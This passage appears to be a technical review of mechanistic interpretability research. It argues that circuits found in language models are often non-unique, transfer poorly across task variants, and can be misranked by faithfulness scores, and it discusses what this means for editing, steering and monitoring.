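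Méloux and colleagues examined the two usual research strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error, and a single circuit had several interpretations consistent with its activations. When they tested two candidate algorithms, each reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 at several locations in the network.

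When U and V were the only components, interchange interventions could rule out the wrong algorithm. A network with six hidden neurons has more sets of neurons to test, and different sets may match different algorithms.

Some of these conflicts are milder than others. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if one neuron copies its value to another, a variable could correctly be assigned to either neuron. Two different algorithms that both reach an IIA of 1 are harder to reconcile, because perhaps only one of them describes how the network works. The results show that perfect scores can't guarantee a single explanation, but not how many explanations fit a language model, because these networks are tiny and contain no attention heads.

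### Different circuits that do the same thing

Makou and colleagues found something similar in the Pythia models. They built sequence-copying prompts from words in four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed set. Drawing three samples of prompts for each condition gave them 75 circuits across the five models. Noising any of these circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so all 75 were necessary by that test.

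The circuits nevertheless contained different edges. For two circuits from the same model and the same frequency band, the average Jaccard index ranged from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. For circuits from different bands, it was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower. Most of the variation therefore came from rerunning the search on new prompts, though the small effect of frequency was statistically reliable.

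Makou and colleagues tested whether the extra edges did anything specific to one band. They started from the core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy difference between the core and the full circuits. These shared edges probably explain how such different circuits can all be necessary, since ablating any of the circuits also ablates edges the model needs.

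A control experiment suggests that the method would have detected real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In those models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

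The evidence that the circuits are completely interchangeable is weaker. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, but circuits found with common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

They also ran interchange interventions in the full model, replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. But these figures come from the layer where the replacement worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By that point the stream may already contain the answer, and replacing it would transfer the answer no matter how the model had computed it. The result is therefore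 weak evidence that the earlier steps were the same.

The unit of ablation affects how complete the shared core looks. In the largest model, keeping only the core's own edges gave about 12% accuracy. Keeping all outgoing connections from the core's components, which Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, raised accuracy by 85 points. A researcher who tested only whole components would conclude that the core was nearly a complete circuit and would miss the many edges that can complete it in different ways.

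### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

Changing word frequency doesn't change the copying task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes, varying the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. One task was entity binding, where a model reads which item is in each of several boxes and must name the item in one of them. The researchers found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models, then noised everything outside each circuit on prompts from the other variants.

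A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated sampling noise. The table counts pairs of variants, with each model counted separately.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
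| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found with questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. However, a small shortfall also counted as a failure if it exceeded the noise. About three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding, so the totals are a poor guide to other tasks. If only one circuit in a pair transfers, it may contain everything in the other. The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are therefore the best evidence that one task can involve more than one mechanism.

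These seven pairs had a median Jaccard index of 0.45. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model averaged 0.37 between frequency bands, although they performed much the same function. The studies used different models and circuit sizes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but overlap alone is a poor way to decide whether two circuits share a mechanism.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms, and so could be mistaken for a single one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on arithmetic scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, while the specialised circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks. The mixed circuit shared 15% of its edges with only the arithmetic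 circuit, 55% with only the entity binding circuit, and 28% with both.

The proposed remedy is to group prompts by which edges seem to matter for each one, then search for circuits within each group. This grouping cleanly separated different tasks, and it largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were no more clearly specialised than circuits found on random groups of prompts.

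### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this leads them to the worse one. They used four tasks already studied in pretrained models, including IOI, and ten small semi-synthetic models, each with a known circuit. On each task they ran four search methods 30 times: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. They kept every circuit the same size as the published or known one.

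Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score measured how close its output probabilities were to the model's on 100 validation prompts, with the complement ablated. The other score measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts (or, for the greater-than task, how often it gave a valid year), always with resampled values in the complement. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness had the lower score on the new prompts, so "worse" means worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour without being the mechanism.

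The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs among circuits from the same method, for each way of ablating the complement on the validation prompts.

| Method | Pretrained models: resampling | Mean | Zero | Known circuits: resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
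| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

With resampling, most of the mistakes were small. In the pretrained models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues tested each new prompt with three different replacement prompts, so where each prompt has one answer, a one-point difference is three runs out of 300. Some of these misrankings could easily be due to chance.

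Mean and zero ablation are also at a disadvantage, because Geng and colleagues judged every ranking against a score that uses resampling. The higher rates for these methods partly reflect the known disagreement between ablations. But some of the disagreements are too large to dismiss. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made alternatives to each known circuit by replacing some of its edges. For one of the ten models, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, while resampling misranked 1.1% and mean ablation misranked none. In the comparisons that zero ablation misranked, the circuit with the higher faithfulness reproduced the model's answers less often, by an average of 61 percentage points.

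Geng and colleagues argue that ablating the complement changes the inputs to the circuit, so a circuit can score well because it copes with those unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both the validation prompts and the new ones. However, they could try up to 50 times per pair, and restored signals can give a circuit information that it wouldn't have computed itself. So the experiment shows that outside inputs can determine which circuit scores higher, but not that they caused every misranking.

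Better agreement also doesn't identify the mechanism in the models with known circuits. On all ten tasks, circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the model at least as often on average as the known circuit did. For one model, 30 different circuits averaged 100% agreement, while the known circuit scored 97.8%. This may be partly because Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the known circuit's components, which gave 177 edges where the original graph had 14. Another circuit of 177 edges could replace connections that contribute nothing with more helpful ones. Even so, a researcher who selected circuits by their agreement with the model would have rejected the known one.

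### Uses that don't need a unique circuit

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not have to be unique. It might be enough that researchers can use it to predict or change what the model does. Philosophers of science also accept that several explanations can coexist when they serve different purposes. On this view, the lack of a unique explanation is a serious problem mainly for researchers who want to understand the computation itself.

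Barez and colleagues list knowledge editing, steering and monitoring among the ways interpretability could make AI safer. For these uses, finding one set of components that works may be enough, even if other sets would work too. But the four tests are not equally relevant to each use.

| Use | Most relevant test | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a behaviour | Noise C | The model can still produce the behaviour by another route |
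| Steer the model towards a behaviour | Denoise C | Setting the circuit's activations doesn't produce the behaviour |
| Monitor for a behaviour | Noise C | The behaviour can occur while the circuit looks inactive |
| Check that no other part holds the answer | Denoise R | Activations outside the circuit can restore the answer |
| Run the circuit on its own | Noise R | The circuit needs information from the rest of the model |

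An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour needs a test that lets the rest of the model react, because it will be able to react after the change. Noise C allows this, but denoise R does not. The engineer should also check whether the change harms performance on unrelated tasks.

Editing a fact usually means replacing one answer with another. The closest test is to denoise C, using a clean prompt whose answer is the new one and a corrupted prompt whose answer is the old one. If inserting the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run produces the new answer, the circuit is a plausible place to make the edit. This is weaker evidence than testing the edit itself, because the experimenter inserts activations on one prompt at a time, while an edit to the weights affects every prompt.

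A monitor that reads the circuit's activations can also raise false alarms. Denoise C helps to assess this risk, because a circuit whose clean activations don't bring about the behaviour can look active when the behaviour is absent. Both editing and monitoring also require tests on variants of the task. The Qwen circuit for the first item in a list accounted for only about a quarter of the model's preference on questions about the eighth item, so a monitor built on it might miss much of what the model does with longer lists.
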